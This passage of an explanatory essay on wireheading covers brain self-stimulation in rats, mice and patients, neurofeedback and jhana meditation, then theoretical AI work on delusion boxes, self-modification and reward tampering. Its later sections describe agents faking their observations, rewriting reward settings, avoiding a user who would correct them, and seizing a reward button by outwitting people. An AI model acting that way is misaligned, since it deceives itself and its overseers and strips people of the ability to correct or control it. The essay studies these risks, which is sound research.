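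Holding one's breath gets more unpleasant the longer it lasts, so learning doesn't push people to do it more and more, whereas raising a prediction would reinforce itself, as it did for the worm. The body can also use carbon dioxide to measure how long someone has gone without breathing, but it has no equally simple measure of how long someone has been too enthusiastic about a plan. Hunger and exhaustion would eventually reveal some mistakes, but not others, such as an unwise choice of career.

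Even the limit on breath-holding can fail. Swimmers who breathe hard before a dive lower the carbon dioxide in their blood without storing much extra oxygen. This delays the urge to breathe, and some pass out underwater before they feel it. The reflex still works, but the swimmers have given it a misleading input. An animal with limited control over valence might find similar ways around the limit. Limited control over valence would therefore be harder to make safe than limited control over breathing.

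### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations make different predictions about which signals should be out of voluntary control and what would happen to an animal that gained it.

| Explanation | Signals that should be out of reach | Result of gaining control |
|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Mainly those that guide choices | The animal inflates them and neglects its needs |
| The control never existed | Any that happen to lack a connection | Possibly no harm |
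| The parts learn from different signals | All learned predictors, including the one for saliva | The predictor becomes inaccurate or stops responding to commands |
| The learner knows too little | Those that reflect rare or delayed consequences | The animal makes honest mistakes |
| Commitment | Emotions that others can recognize | Others take advantage of it |

People can't salivate on command. Byrnes's point about different training signals predicts this and also covers valence, whereas the wireheading explanation doesn't predict it. Commitment can't be the whole explanation either, because people can't simply decide to like a food they have always hated, even when nobody else knows or cares. The wireheading explanation would gain support if valence were harder to control than saliva or pupil size, but it isn't clear how to compare them fairly.

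Simulations could test the explanations more directly. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns from those rewards during its life. The agents hunt for food, and their chances of dying or having offspring depend on their age and energy. Researchers could add a gene for an internal action that raises the agent's own predictions, and see whether the gene spreads, disappears or its effect settles at a low strength. If the gene disappeared, they could check whether its carriers had been inflating their predictions or making ordinary errors. To test Frank's explanation, they could let agents steal from each other in some populations and keep them solitary in others. No published experiment seems to have done this.

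Even a clear result would show only that selection can remove the control, not that it did so in the ancestors of living animals. Biologists would need traces of that history, such as a pathway from the planner to valence that forms in young animals and later disappears, or a circuit that blocks such a pathway in one species but not in a close relative. It would also help if living animals had heritable differences in control, because researchers could then compare how many offspring they have.

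## How much control over their reward systems do people and animals have?

Comparing animals with more and less control over their predictors makes sense only if some animals have such control. So far, the descriptive claim that the planner can't set the predictor's output directly has rested mostly on introspection, but experiments can test it better. In some experiments, researchers gave people or animals an artificial way to stimulate their own reward systems, and in others, people and mice tried to change the same systems without artificial stimulation.

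### A lever wired to the brain

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current into their own brains, especially when the electrode was in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain. Olds later described rats that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 24 hours. Some rats in such experiments went without food, water and rest until they collapsed.

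The current affected every kind of cell near the electrode, so these experiments couldn't show which cells mattered. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) gave mice a light-sensitive protein in the dopamine neurons of one part of the midbrain, so that a laser could activate those neurons selectively. Untrained mice readily learned to press a lever for the laser, although they got no food or other natural reward. They also kept pressing, whereas mice that press for food slow down as they get full.

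The mice did have some kind of limit, though. When the researchers changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice changed how fast they pressed, as if to keep the stimulation at a certain rate. A mouse that wanted as much stimulation as possible would have pressed as fast as it could all along.

In theory, the value of such a lever could grow without limit, depending on how the laser changes the temporal-difference error. If each pulse adds 2 to what the error would otherwise be, the lever's value rises to 2 and stops, because the error is then zero. In that case the laser works like a very small meal. But if each pulse fixes the error at 2, however high the prediction already is, the value never stops rising. With a learning rate of 0.1, it rises by 0.2 per pulse and reaches 10 after 50 pulses. It soon exceeds the value of any meal, because food stops raising a prediction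 once the animal fully expects it.

Animals can learn to trigger their own dopamine neurons without a lever. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, researchers stimulated mice's dopamine neurons whenever the mice made a chosen spontaneous movement. At first the mice did several things more often, including similar movements and whatever they had been doing a few seconds before the stimulation. With repetition, they narrowed these down to the movement that triggered it. The worm's accident was much the same, except that here the researchers' equipment connected the movement to the signal. This is good evidence for premise 2, since trial and error would probably find such a connection if a brain already had one.

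But self-stimulation doesn't always overpower other motives. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice poked their noses into a hole to stimulate their dopamine neurons. Later, every third stimulation came with an electric shock to the feet. Some mice quickly cut back, while others carried on despite the shocks.

### Two patients

The human evidence is much more limited, and some of it comes from an experiment that should never have happened. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and a long history of suicidal depression. The researchers stimulated his septal region and reported that this produced pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation, which they then used to try to change his sexual orientation. He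 could also stimulate himself by pressing a button. According to accounts of the case, he pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session, or about once every ten seconds, and protested when the researchers disconnected him.

Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that Robert Heath claimed septal stimulation could relieve homicidal mania, depression and delusions, sometimes for a long time. Because he was not a neutral observer, the descriptions of what the patient felt deserve more caution than the number of presses, which is hard to misjudge.

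Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a different kind of case in 1986. A woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and could adjust the current herself. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she used the device all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back soon afterward. In effect, she was asking them to restrict her control over her own reward system, as the anti-wireheading argument says evolution does for everyone.

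Someone who presses a button a thousand times may enjoy each press or may only want the next one. Kent Berridge, who ran the experiment on salt-deprived rats, has argued that electrodes of this kind mainly produce wanting. Some of his evidence comes from the facial expressions of rats, which lick their lips at tastes they like and gape at tastes they dislike. In 1991, he and Elliot Valenstein reported that electrical stimulation could make rats eat more without making them react to sugar as if they liked it better. Heath's patient did report pleasure, but he also reported sexual motivation, and someone else describing his experience could easily mistake strong desire for enjoyment.

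Wanting is enough for the anti-wireheading argument, because an agent that chooses by valence will keep pressing if the thought of pressing has high valence, whether or not it enjoys the result.

### Kittens in the rain

None of these subjects could have produced the effect without equipment. Byrnes uses crying to explain what people can do unaided. He can summon a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, because one of his predictors has learned to associate thoughts like that with crying. But he also cried when a boss yelled at him, even though he very much wanted not to.

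Byrnes influences the predictor by picturing the kittens, a thought it already scores highly for crying, and it responds as it would to any such thought. To set its output directly, he would have to be able to cry just by deciding to, even while thinking about a bus timetable.

Persuasion also takes up attention. While someone pictures a beach to feel enthusiastic, they aren't thinking about their tax return. When they go back to the tax return, the predictor scores it again. This makes persuasion less useful for both wireheading and getting chores done.

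In a 2008 study by Mauricio Delgado and colleagues, people in a brain scanner saw colored squares, one of which meant that they might win money. Sometimes they had to think of something calming in nature when they saw the square, such as a blue ocean for a blue square. When they did, they sweated less and the square produced less activity in the striatum, a region that responds to expected rewards. Psychologists call this cognitive regulation. It is related to reappraisal, in which people change how they feel about something by thinking about it differently.

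People can therefore reduce their response to an expected reward, but here they did it by replacing one thought with another. The anti-wireheading argument is about control that can raise predictions. Lowering them is less dangerous, because an agent that lowers its own prediction gets a negative error, and learning then discourages it from doing so again.

### Watching one's own midbrain

People can try to increase activity in their reward systems through neurofeedback, in which they watch a live measurement of their own brain activity and look for ways to change it. Sulzer, Sitaram and colleagues (2013), in *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, tested whether people could voluntarily control the part of the midbrain that contains most of the brain's dopamine neurons. People in a scanner imagined rewarding scenes while a ball on a screen showed how active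 the region was, and they tried to make the ball rise. According to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse's summary, *Voluntary Control of Brain Reward Circuitry*, the participants mastered the task, and romantic or sexual images worked best.

Here again, people influence the signal indirectly, through what they think about, but with better feedback. If they could set it directly, thinking of a bus timetable would work as well as thinking of romance.

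Seeing the ball rise could also have caused some of the activity, because dopamine neurons respond to unexpected good news, and a rising ball is good news to someone trying to raise it. To rule this out, researchers need a comparison group that sees a misleading ball, and a test without any ball.

*Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) combined data on 59 people from two earlier studies, including the one by Sulzer and colleagues. Most had received accurate feedback on their midbrain activity, but about 16 had received inverted feedback, which went down when the activity went up. Everyone had also tried to raise the activity without feedback, once before the training and once after.

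For each person, Hellrung and colleagues calculated

(imagining − resting, after training) − (imagining − resting, before training)

where each term is the activity of the midbrain. The average was 0.01 in one of the groups with accurate feedback and −0.02 in the other. In the group with inverted feedback it was −0.05, and the differences between the groups were well within what chance would produce. On average, then, training with accurate feedback didn't make people any better at raising midbrain activity on their own. This doesn't mean that imagining a reward has no effect on the midbrain, because the calculation subtracts whatever people could already do before the training.

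Individuals differed widely. Among people who got accurate feedback, those who improved more during training also tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of 0.62), but this wasn't true of people who got inverted feedback. Those who did better also showed larger increases in activity in brain regions used for demanding mental tasks. Perhaps a few people did learn something. But if the average change is about zero, others must have got worse, and it would take a second test of the same people to show that the improvement was more than luck.

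The evidence that neurofeedback teaches a lasting skill is mixed. Hellrung and colleagues note that a 2016 study by MacInnes and colleagues did find that the group as a whole kept its improvement after the training ended.

Even a lasting skill might not change what people want. In *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults*, Gu, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce craving for video games in 20 young people at risk of gaming addiction. In a preregistered trial, they randomly assigned participants to watch a line on a screen that showed activity in either the dopamine midbrain or an unrelated region. Participants didn't know which region they were watching. Both groups tried to lower the line with whatever mental strategies helped them against craving.

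After two sessions, the group with real feedback had lowered its midbrain activity more than the other group. But craving fell in both groups. The median rating across all participants dropped from 61 to 40, and it was still only 43 a month later. Control over the midbrain probably didn't cause the drop, though with only 20 participants, a moderate difference between the groups could easily go undetected. Participants might instead have tried harder to resist games because they were in a study about resisting them.

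If the midbrain signal can change without a matching change in craving, then the signal and valence are different things, and control over one doesn't guarantee control over the other. The scanner also measures changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, which is another reason to be careful about treating the height of a ball as the output of a predictor.

### Sugar for dopamine

Mice can't follow instructions to imagine something, but they can learn what brings a reward. Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, measured dopamine in the cortex with implanted cells that glow differently when dopamine reaches them. In untrained mice, dopamine surged about once every 140 seconds without a reward or signal to trigger it. The researchers then rewarded the mice for these surges. A computer checked the dopamine level four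 times a second and released a drop of sugar water if the level was above a threshold. Each drop raised the threshold slightly, and the threshold fell again over the next few minutes if no more drops followed.

Nine mice had this training. Little changed on the first day, but on the second, their dopamine level climbed over an hour. The surges also became larger and more frequent, and lasted 43 seconds on average instead of 12. They now began about 5 seconds before the mouse started licking the spout, whereas before training they had typically begun 11 seconds after.

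The next day, the mice got no sugar, and the rise disappeared. The researchers tested three of the mice further, and the rise returned when the sugar did and disappeared again when the sugar stopped. Three other mice, which got sugar at random times, showed no rise.

Foo and colleagues conclude that mice can control their cortical dopamine voluntarily, and that they probably have some internal sense of its level. But the equipment may have made expecting sugar self-fulfilling. Suppose that cortical dopamine rises when a mouse expects sugar. A mouse that happens to expect a drop would then trigger one, which would strengthen the expectation next time. For the mice that got sugar at random, expecting it made no difference to whether it came. On this explanation, the trained mice's predictors correctly learned that sugar was coming, and the mice never controlled their dopamine voluntarily. The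 timing fits this explanation, because a mouse that expects sugar would start licking after the dopamine surge, not before it.

The researchers could check this by clearly signaling that sugar will be unavailable for the next minute and recording dopamine during that time. If the mice were only expecting sugar, the surges should mostly stop. If they had learned to produce surges at will, they might sometimes still do so, although they would have little reason to.

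On either explanation, the mice raised their dopamine to get the sugar. If raising it had been rewarding in itself, they would have had a reason to continue after the sugar stopped. They didn't continue, so this wasn't wireheading. But the measurements came from the part of the cortex that handles touch, and the dopamine neurons that supply it don't seem to supply the striatum. Byrnes thinks the valence predictor is in the striatum, so the mice may have raised a signal that has little to do with valence.

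Dopamine in the striatum seems to guide what mice do even when nobody is rewarding them. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* reports that natural fluctuations in striatal dopamine changed which movements mice made, and in what order, as they explored. A model that chose movements to maximize dopamine could reproduce their behavior. If mice do choose movements this way, any thought or twitch that raised striatal dopamine without an actual reward should soon dominate their behavior. This doesn't happen in healthy mice, so probably either they have no such thought or movement available, or something in the brain stops it from working for long.

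Repeating the sugar experiment in the striatum would be a much better test of the descriptive claim. Researchers would reward mice for raising striatal dopamine until the mice were good at it, then stop the reward. If the mice kept raising it and began to lose interest in food, they would be wireheading without brain stimulation.

### Joy on purpose

Meditation is the most serious challenge to the descriptive claim. Buddhists have practised the jhanas, a series of eight meditative states, for over two thousand years, and the first three are meant to produce intense joy or happiness. Davies already suspected that long practice might give meditators some control over pleasure. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) scanned the brain of a man who claimed to have this control.

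The meditator was 53 and had practised for about 6,000 hours over 17 years. He compared the first jhana to continuous multiple orgasms, and the second to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he had most wished for. In the scanner, he rested, concentrated on his breath and then went through the second to fifth jhanas, spending about two minutes in each. The researchers left out the first jhana because it made his head move too much.

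They were mainly interested in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that responds to food, sex, music and money. Averaged over the four jhanas, its signal was 0.88% higher than at rest, but nearly all of this increase came from the second jhana. In the third, which he described as very blissful, the signal was near its resting level, and in the fifth it was below that level.

Hagerty and colleagues suggest that the meditator may have been running out of dopamine. Alternatively, the accumbens may respond mostly when things turn out better than expected, so its activity would fall as the joy went on, even if the joy didn't fade. One session isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The jhanas also always came in the same order, so the effect of each one is hard to separate from the effect of time.

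The researchers looked for signs that he was just triggering his reward predictors by thinking of something pleasant, as Byrnes does with the kittens. If he had been picturing a happy memory, the parts of his brain that deal with sight and hearing should have become more active, but they became less active. Areas that control movement were also less active, so he probably wasn't inducing a trance by rocking. This rules out the most obvious tricks, but some thoughts don't produce strong activity in the visual or auditory cortex, and a wordless feeling of having succeeded might produce none.

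The researchers' own suggestion is a feedback loop. Meditators learn to follow each part of a breath closely, which gives them a constant supply of tiny tasks that they can complete. Each success might be slightly rewarding, and normally the next sight or sound would interrupt the feeling before it could build up. For illustration, suppose that the pleasure at each moment is 1 plus a share k of the pleasure a moment earlier. It then settles at

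1/(1 − k)

If interruptions keep k at 0.5, the pleasure settles at 2. If concentration raises k to 0.95, it settles at 20, even though each breath is no more rewarding. This would explain why the joy depends on shutting out distractions. It would also make jhana an unusual case, because the meditator would be creating conditions in which pleasure builds up by itself, rather than choosing a level of pleasure.

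A later study makes it seem more likely that jhanas are real, repeatable states. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* scanned another expert 27 times over five days with a much stronger scanner, and found that activity in the thalamus and several networks of the cortex was fairly consistent from one run to the next. But the study measured consistency rather than reward, and it had only one participant. It reports that only two earlier studies had examined brain activity during jhana.

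### Is jhana wireheading?

If the 2013 case is typical, some people can give themselves intense pleasure without accomplishing anything. That goes against Davies's claim that decisions can't control pleasure. It doesn't directly contradict Byrnes's claim, which is about valence. To contradict Byrnes's claim, a meditator would have to make an unappealing thought, such as the thought of filling in a tax return, appealing without changing it. Nobody seems to have asked the meditator in the 2013 case to try this. He probably couldn't have done it during the jhana, because inner speech fades in these states and attention stays on the object of meditation.

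But control over pleasure should eventually affect valence, because pleasure helps train the valence predictor in Byrnes's model. If the second jhana trains it as strongly as cocaine did in the earlier example, the score for the thought of meditating would rise from 0 to nearly 33 after ten sessions. Few other activities could then compete with meditating, and it should be about as hard to get the meditator to stop as it is to get a rat to stop pressing its lever.

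Meditators, however, say that they reach the same jhana state faster and with less effort as the years go by, and they report no withdrawal symptoms when they stop. The electrodes may have produced wanting without much liking, while jhana may produce liking without much wanting. The pleasure may also be less extreme than it sounds. Hagerty and colleagues found only a moderate rise in nucleus accumbens activity, and they suggest that a modest signal can seem enormous when the rest of the brain is quiet. The model could also be wrong about how strongly pleasure trains valence.

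The training needed may explain why evolution hasn't eliminated the ability. As with the worm, an edit that takes many steps is hard to find by accident. People don't discover jhana by accident often enough for it to affect how many children they have by much, and those who learn it usually have teachers and very old instructions. But the man had practised for 6,000 hours by the time of the scan, and he may have needed fewer before he first succeeded. If many people could learn it in a few weeks, this explanation would be much weaker.

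Hagerty and colleagues worry about the danger themselves. They make much the same evolutionary argument as Davies, and add that a meditation could be harmful if it took away people's desire to get an education or work towards long-term goals. But they think it might do less damage than the overeating and drugs people already use to stimulate themselves.

It is unclear whether meditators neglect the rest of their lives. After 17 years of practice, the man in the study was still organized enough to take part in two experiments several months apart, which one wouldn't expect of someone who did nothing but meditate. But people whom jhana had made unwilling to do anything else wouldn't volunteer for brain scans. Monks who practise jhana have few children, but their vows of celibacy are enough to explain that.

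A useful study would follow a large group of beginners for several years, including those who dropped out. Researchers would record how long each person took to reach the first jhana, how many hours they then chose to spend in it, and what happened to their work, friendships and health. They could also ask people to choose between dull tasks before and after meditating. If the tasks became more attractive, jhana would be affecting valence outside meditation. If people could also choose which task became attractive, that would be strong evidence against the descriptive claim.

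## Would a foresighted agent choose to edit its own predictor?

The worm learned to edit its predictor by accident, and the rats with electrodes found out what the lever did by pressing it. An agent that can plan can consider an edit before making it, as Davies did when he decided against a pleasure button. Whether the agent would also decide against the edit depends on how it compares its future with and without the edit.

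### One edit, two rules

Suppose a clever worm is planning its next ten days. If it forages, it will find food worth 5 a day, and its predictor will correctly read 5. It could instead set its predictor permanently to 100. The edit takes no time, but the worm knows that it would then lose interest in foraging and find no food.

The worm could choose by adding up the readings it will get. Editing gives 10 × 100 = 1,000 and foraging gives 10 × 5 = 50, so it edits. Or it could use current-value evaluation, which means judging the future by the values it has now. It then pictures the ten days without food that would follow editing and scores each one 0 with its current, unedited predictor. Foraging still scores 50, so it forages.

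If xₜ is what happens on day t, the first rule maximizes Σ Vₜ(xₜ) and the second maximizes Σ V₀(xₜ), where Vₜ is the predictor the worm will have on that day and V₀ is the one it has now. Both rules use the same forecast. Under the first rule, a worm that edits its predictor knows that no food will come, but it scores that future with the edited predictor, whose output no longer depends on food.

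A worm that relied mostly on its current values could still choose to edit its predictor. If it gave future readings a weight of w and its current values the rest, editing would score 1,000w and foraging would still score 50, so it would edit if w were more than 5%. If it could set the predictor to 1,000 instead of 100, it would edit if w were more than 0.5%.

An agent that judges edits by its current values could still choose some of them. For example, a person might make doing their tax return feel attractive for an hour if they already value the refund.

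### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what ideal planners would do if they could falsify their own observations. They based these planners on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable explanation of what it has observed. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying how a perfect planner would behave.

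Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At every step the agent writes a small program for the box, which can pass on observations from the world or replace them with anything the agent likes. A reinforcement-learning agent gets its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of its observations, so it can program the box to deliver a 1 every time.

At first the agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects to earn honestly if there is a box. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that a world without a box would always pay 1. The agent will therefore start using the box, at the latest, when

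P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 per step at the intended task has to be 67% sure of the box before it switches, and one that earns 0.9 has to be 91% sure. Doing well at the task can delay the switch but doesn't prevent it, because the agent can become more certain by exploring.

Two other kinds of agent would also use the box. A goal-seeking agent would fake the observations that show success if that were quicker than succeeding. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly would have the box send something easy to predict. Only an agent that tries to learn as much as possible about the world would mostly leave the box alone, since it can't learn anything from observations it has made up. Ring and Orseau give arguments for these results rather than full proofs.

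The box doesn't change the agent's predictor, but the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box for the same reason the first worm edits. Both care about the numbers they will receive, not what those numbers were supposed to measure.

### Caring about the dogs

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a more general way to keep agents from deluding themselves. He proposed that an agent should compute how well things are going from its model of the world, not directly from its observations. For example, he can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about their happiness, he wants his beliefs about them to be accurate. He can still watch a film without changing his picture of the real world, because he knows the film is make-believe.

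Hibbard analyzes two very small artificial worlds. In one, the agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts the value of an on/off variable, which can change only at every fourth step, at random. An agent that observes the variable accurately can predict three of every four steps correctly and guess the fourth correctly half the time, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it keeps a delusion box switched on, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off, because falsified observations would make its predictions worse and earn it fewer points.

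Two examples don't prove that every agent of this kind is safe. Hibbard acknowledges that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need its senses, so it would lose nothing by falsifying them. His method also requires the designer to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" might match nothing in the model, or the wrong thing.

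Two years later, Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) explains why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his wife. He values them now, so he counts this as a bad outcome. The second worm reasons the same way. This reasoning depends on an accurate model, but Hibbard thinks that simpler problems, such as trying to dry one's hair with a pistol, will come first for agents with bad models.

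### Knowing what the edit will do

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a later self with other goals wouldn't pursue the present ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument and finds that it holds only for some agents. The agents in the paper can replace their own utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, at any time. They differ in which utility function they use to score the future and in whether they expect replacing it to change what they do.

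Here is how their three types would deal with the worm's choice:

| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act on | Worth of editing | Worth of not editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later values | Either its present or its later values | 1,000 | 50 |
| Ignorant | Its present values | Its present values | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | Its present values | Its later values | 0 | 50 |

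The ignorant worm cares about the right thing, but it assumes it will keep foraging whatever it does to itself. It therefore sees no reason either to edit its predictor or to avoid doing so, and it may edit by chance and then starve.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that makes its utility function return 1 for everything. A hedonistic agent will enter the command because doing so gives it the highest possible total utility, which is 1/(1 − γ) if it discounts each later step by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9, that total is 10, compared with 6 for an agent that averages 0.6 per step by playing chess. A realistic agent won't enter the command, because it foresees that its later self would no longer try to win.

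Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, every later version of it will also act optimally by its original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, such as to run faster. Hibbard had a similar result, but he assumed that the agent would change itself only for a strict improvement. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

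But the theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must plan perfectly and know exactly what each modification would do. Its utility function must score only what happens in the world, not the modifications themselves, and the modifications must affect its observations only through its actions. An agent that misunderstood a modification could still ruin itself.

The theorem also doesn't cover the delusion box. If the chess agent's utility function counts the rewards it receives, a realistic agent will keep that function but might still alter the chess program so that losing is rewarded. The agent will reliably avoid both kinds of cheating only if it judges the future by its present values and those values concern chess rather than the reward signal.

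### Rocks and diamonds

In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to reward functions. They credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had designed a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. Instead of maximizing Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), the agent maximizes

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t, R is the reward for that state, and Θₜ and Θₖ are the reward function's settings at time t and at the current time k. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization.

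They illustrate it with a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent crosses the square where the user stands, the user corrects the mistake. On two other squares, the agent can switch the reward settings itself.

An agent that maximizes the rewards it will receive sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. An agent that uses its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its behavior, avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that uses its current reward function and plans as if it would always follow it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings. The user corrects it, and it then collects diamonds.

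Like the ignorant worm, this last agent is indifferent. Indifference was a weakness in the worm, but here it is useful because it lets the user correct a mistake. It also means the agent won't protect a good reward function from accidents, so the better design depends on whether mistakes or accidents are the bigger worry.

These results also have conditions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward must depend on the state of the world and not on later settings of the reward function. For the agent that avoids the user, the settings must also carry no information about the world. Otherwise, the agent might change them just to learn from the user's reaction.

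In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on what the agent believes, not on what the camera shows. An agent that put up the pictures itself can still know that the goal area is empty. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent's model records 90% confidence in one possibility as (0.9, 0.1). If the model changes and records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will calculate the reward as if the agent were 90% sure of the other possibility.

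### Does training make an agent want reward?

The designer of a theoretical agent can choose which rule it follows, but researchers disagree about which rule training will produce.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's motives without usually becoming one of them. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can have only one. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the thoughts that led to it, which were probably about trash. If the robot later learns what the button does and considers pressing it, Turner thinks it would decline. Thoughts about trash would still guide its choices, he argues, and pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead.

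The usual objection is that training favors whatever gets the most reward, so it should favor agents that want reward. Turner replies that training favors everything that correlates with reward just as strongly. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favors agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for spreading genes, but few animals aim to spread them.

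In a 2023 note, Turner limits the claim to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly from its rewards, without a model of the world. He hadn't analyzed training that starts with a language model that has already learned a great deal. He accepts that AIXI would pursue reward, and expects that intelligent agents will often care about it a little. He also thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That looks like choosing reward without the task, although he doesn't assume that pleasure and reward are the same thing.

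Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about an advanced agent that must learn its goal, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Such an agent would treat its rewards as evidence of what it is supposed to achieve. The robot's rewards could mean that people want trash in the bin, or that they want someone to press the button. No observation can refute the second explanation, since every reward the robot has received came from a button press.

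The robot could test the explanations by pressing the button without touching any trash. Suppose clearing trash is worth 5 a day for ten days and the test takes one day. If the button explanation is right, the robot can collect 100 on each of the other nine days, for a total of 900. If it is wrong, the robot goes back to work and earns 45. Without the test, it earns 50. The test is worth running if the robot thinks the button explanation has more than about a 0.6% chance of being right.

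The argument needs all of the following to be true:

- The agent can think of the button explanation, as a person could.
- It weighs what it could gain by finding out more, and acts accordingly.
- It has no strong bias in favor of the explanation its designers intended.
- The test costs little, whichever explanation is right.
- It has enough possible actions that some of them would give it control of the button.
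- It can outwit people who try to stop it.

If the last two hold, people can't count on getting the button back. The researchers conclude in The Decoder that humans would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

The second and third assumptions are the easiest to dispute. Turner's robot doesn't reason about what its rewards were evidence for. Training has already made it care about trash, so even a successful test would only teach it a fact about buttons. Training might also bias an agent towards trash because the agent encountered trash long before it understood the button. As Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out, the fifth assumption fails for an AI system with only a few simple actions, but access to the internet could provide many complex ones.

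Cohen and colleagues also discuss training methods that might avoid the problem, such as having the agent imitate people or plan only for the near future, and explain their concerns about each. Their argument is most convincing for an agent that explicitly works out its goal from its rewards and then plans to achieve it, while Turner's is most convincing for one whose habits and values came directly from training. Which argument applies better to real systems depends largely on which description fits them, and experiments on language models have begun to provide evidence about that.

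### A weak wish to feel good

Byrnes takes a position in between. He distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which an agent would like more reward but also cares about other things, from a strong drive, in which it would do anything to get more. He thinks nearly all people have the weak drive, as a wish to feel good, and that it would be hard to avoid in an AI system built like a brain, but he doesn't think the strong drive is inevitable.

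An agent can want reward only if it has a concept of reward and learning gives that concept some of the credit when things go well. The credit-assignment rule from the prize example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone eats cake worth 10 while thinking of both cake and feeling good. The two concepts start with a weight of 0 and share the credit equally, so each ends up with a weight of 5. If nine different pleasures, each worth 10, all come with the concept of feeling good, that concept ends up with a weight of 9 and each pleasure with a weight of only 1. Turner mentions a similar possibility, that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward because they are what the tasks have in common.

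If the person thinks of cake first and notices feeling good only afterwards, cake can get most or all of the credit, as skill could in the prize example. Byrnes thinks this timing and innate limits on which concepts can get credit might keep the drive weak but probably wouldn't remove it.

Even a weak drive tempted the worm that gave future readings a weight of just over 5%, because the worm multiplied that weight by 1,000. Byrnes's agent instead scores the thought of editing by the weights of the concepts in it, without this multiplication, so "a reading of 1,000" may be hardly more exciting than "a reading of 100." The thought may also include starving or losing a family, which can easily outweigh a general wish to feel good.

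Byrnes thinks this protection depends on the predictor being imperfect. If his own predictor matched the reward exactly, it would give cocaine a very high score even though he has never tried it. But designers can't simply avoid accurate predictors, because a predictor has to learn a good deal about the reward before the agent wants anything its designers intended.

Turner makes a related point about learning methods that are mathematically guaranteed to find the best possible behavior. Suppose an agent could earn 5 per step at home, which is worth 50 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. A drug twenty steps away would give a single reward of 1,000, which is worth about 122 now. A method with such a guarantee must send the agent to get the drug. But the guarantee depends on thorough exploration, and Turner argues that a real agent that tried everything at least once would soon kill itself.

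Byrnes's warning about accurate predictors concerns tampering with the ground-truth signal, for example with an electrode. Editing the predictor brings no reward, so a perfect predictor would correctly predict zero reward for that plan.

### Refusing to be corrected

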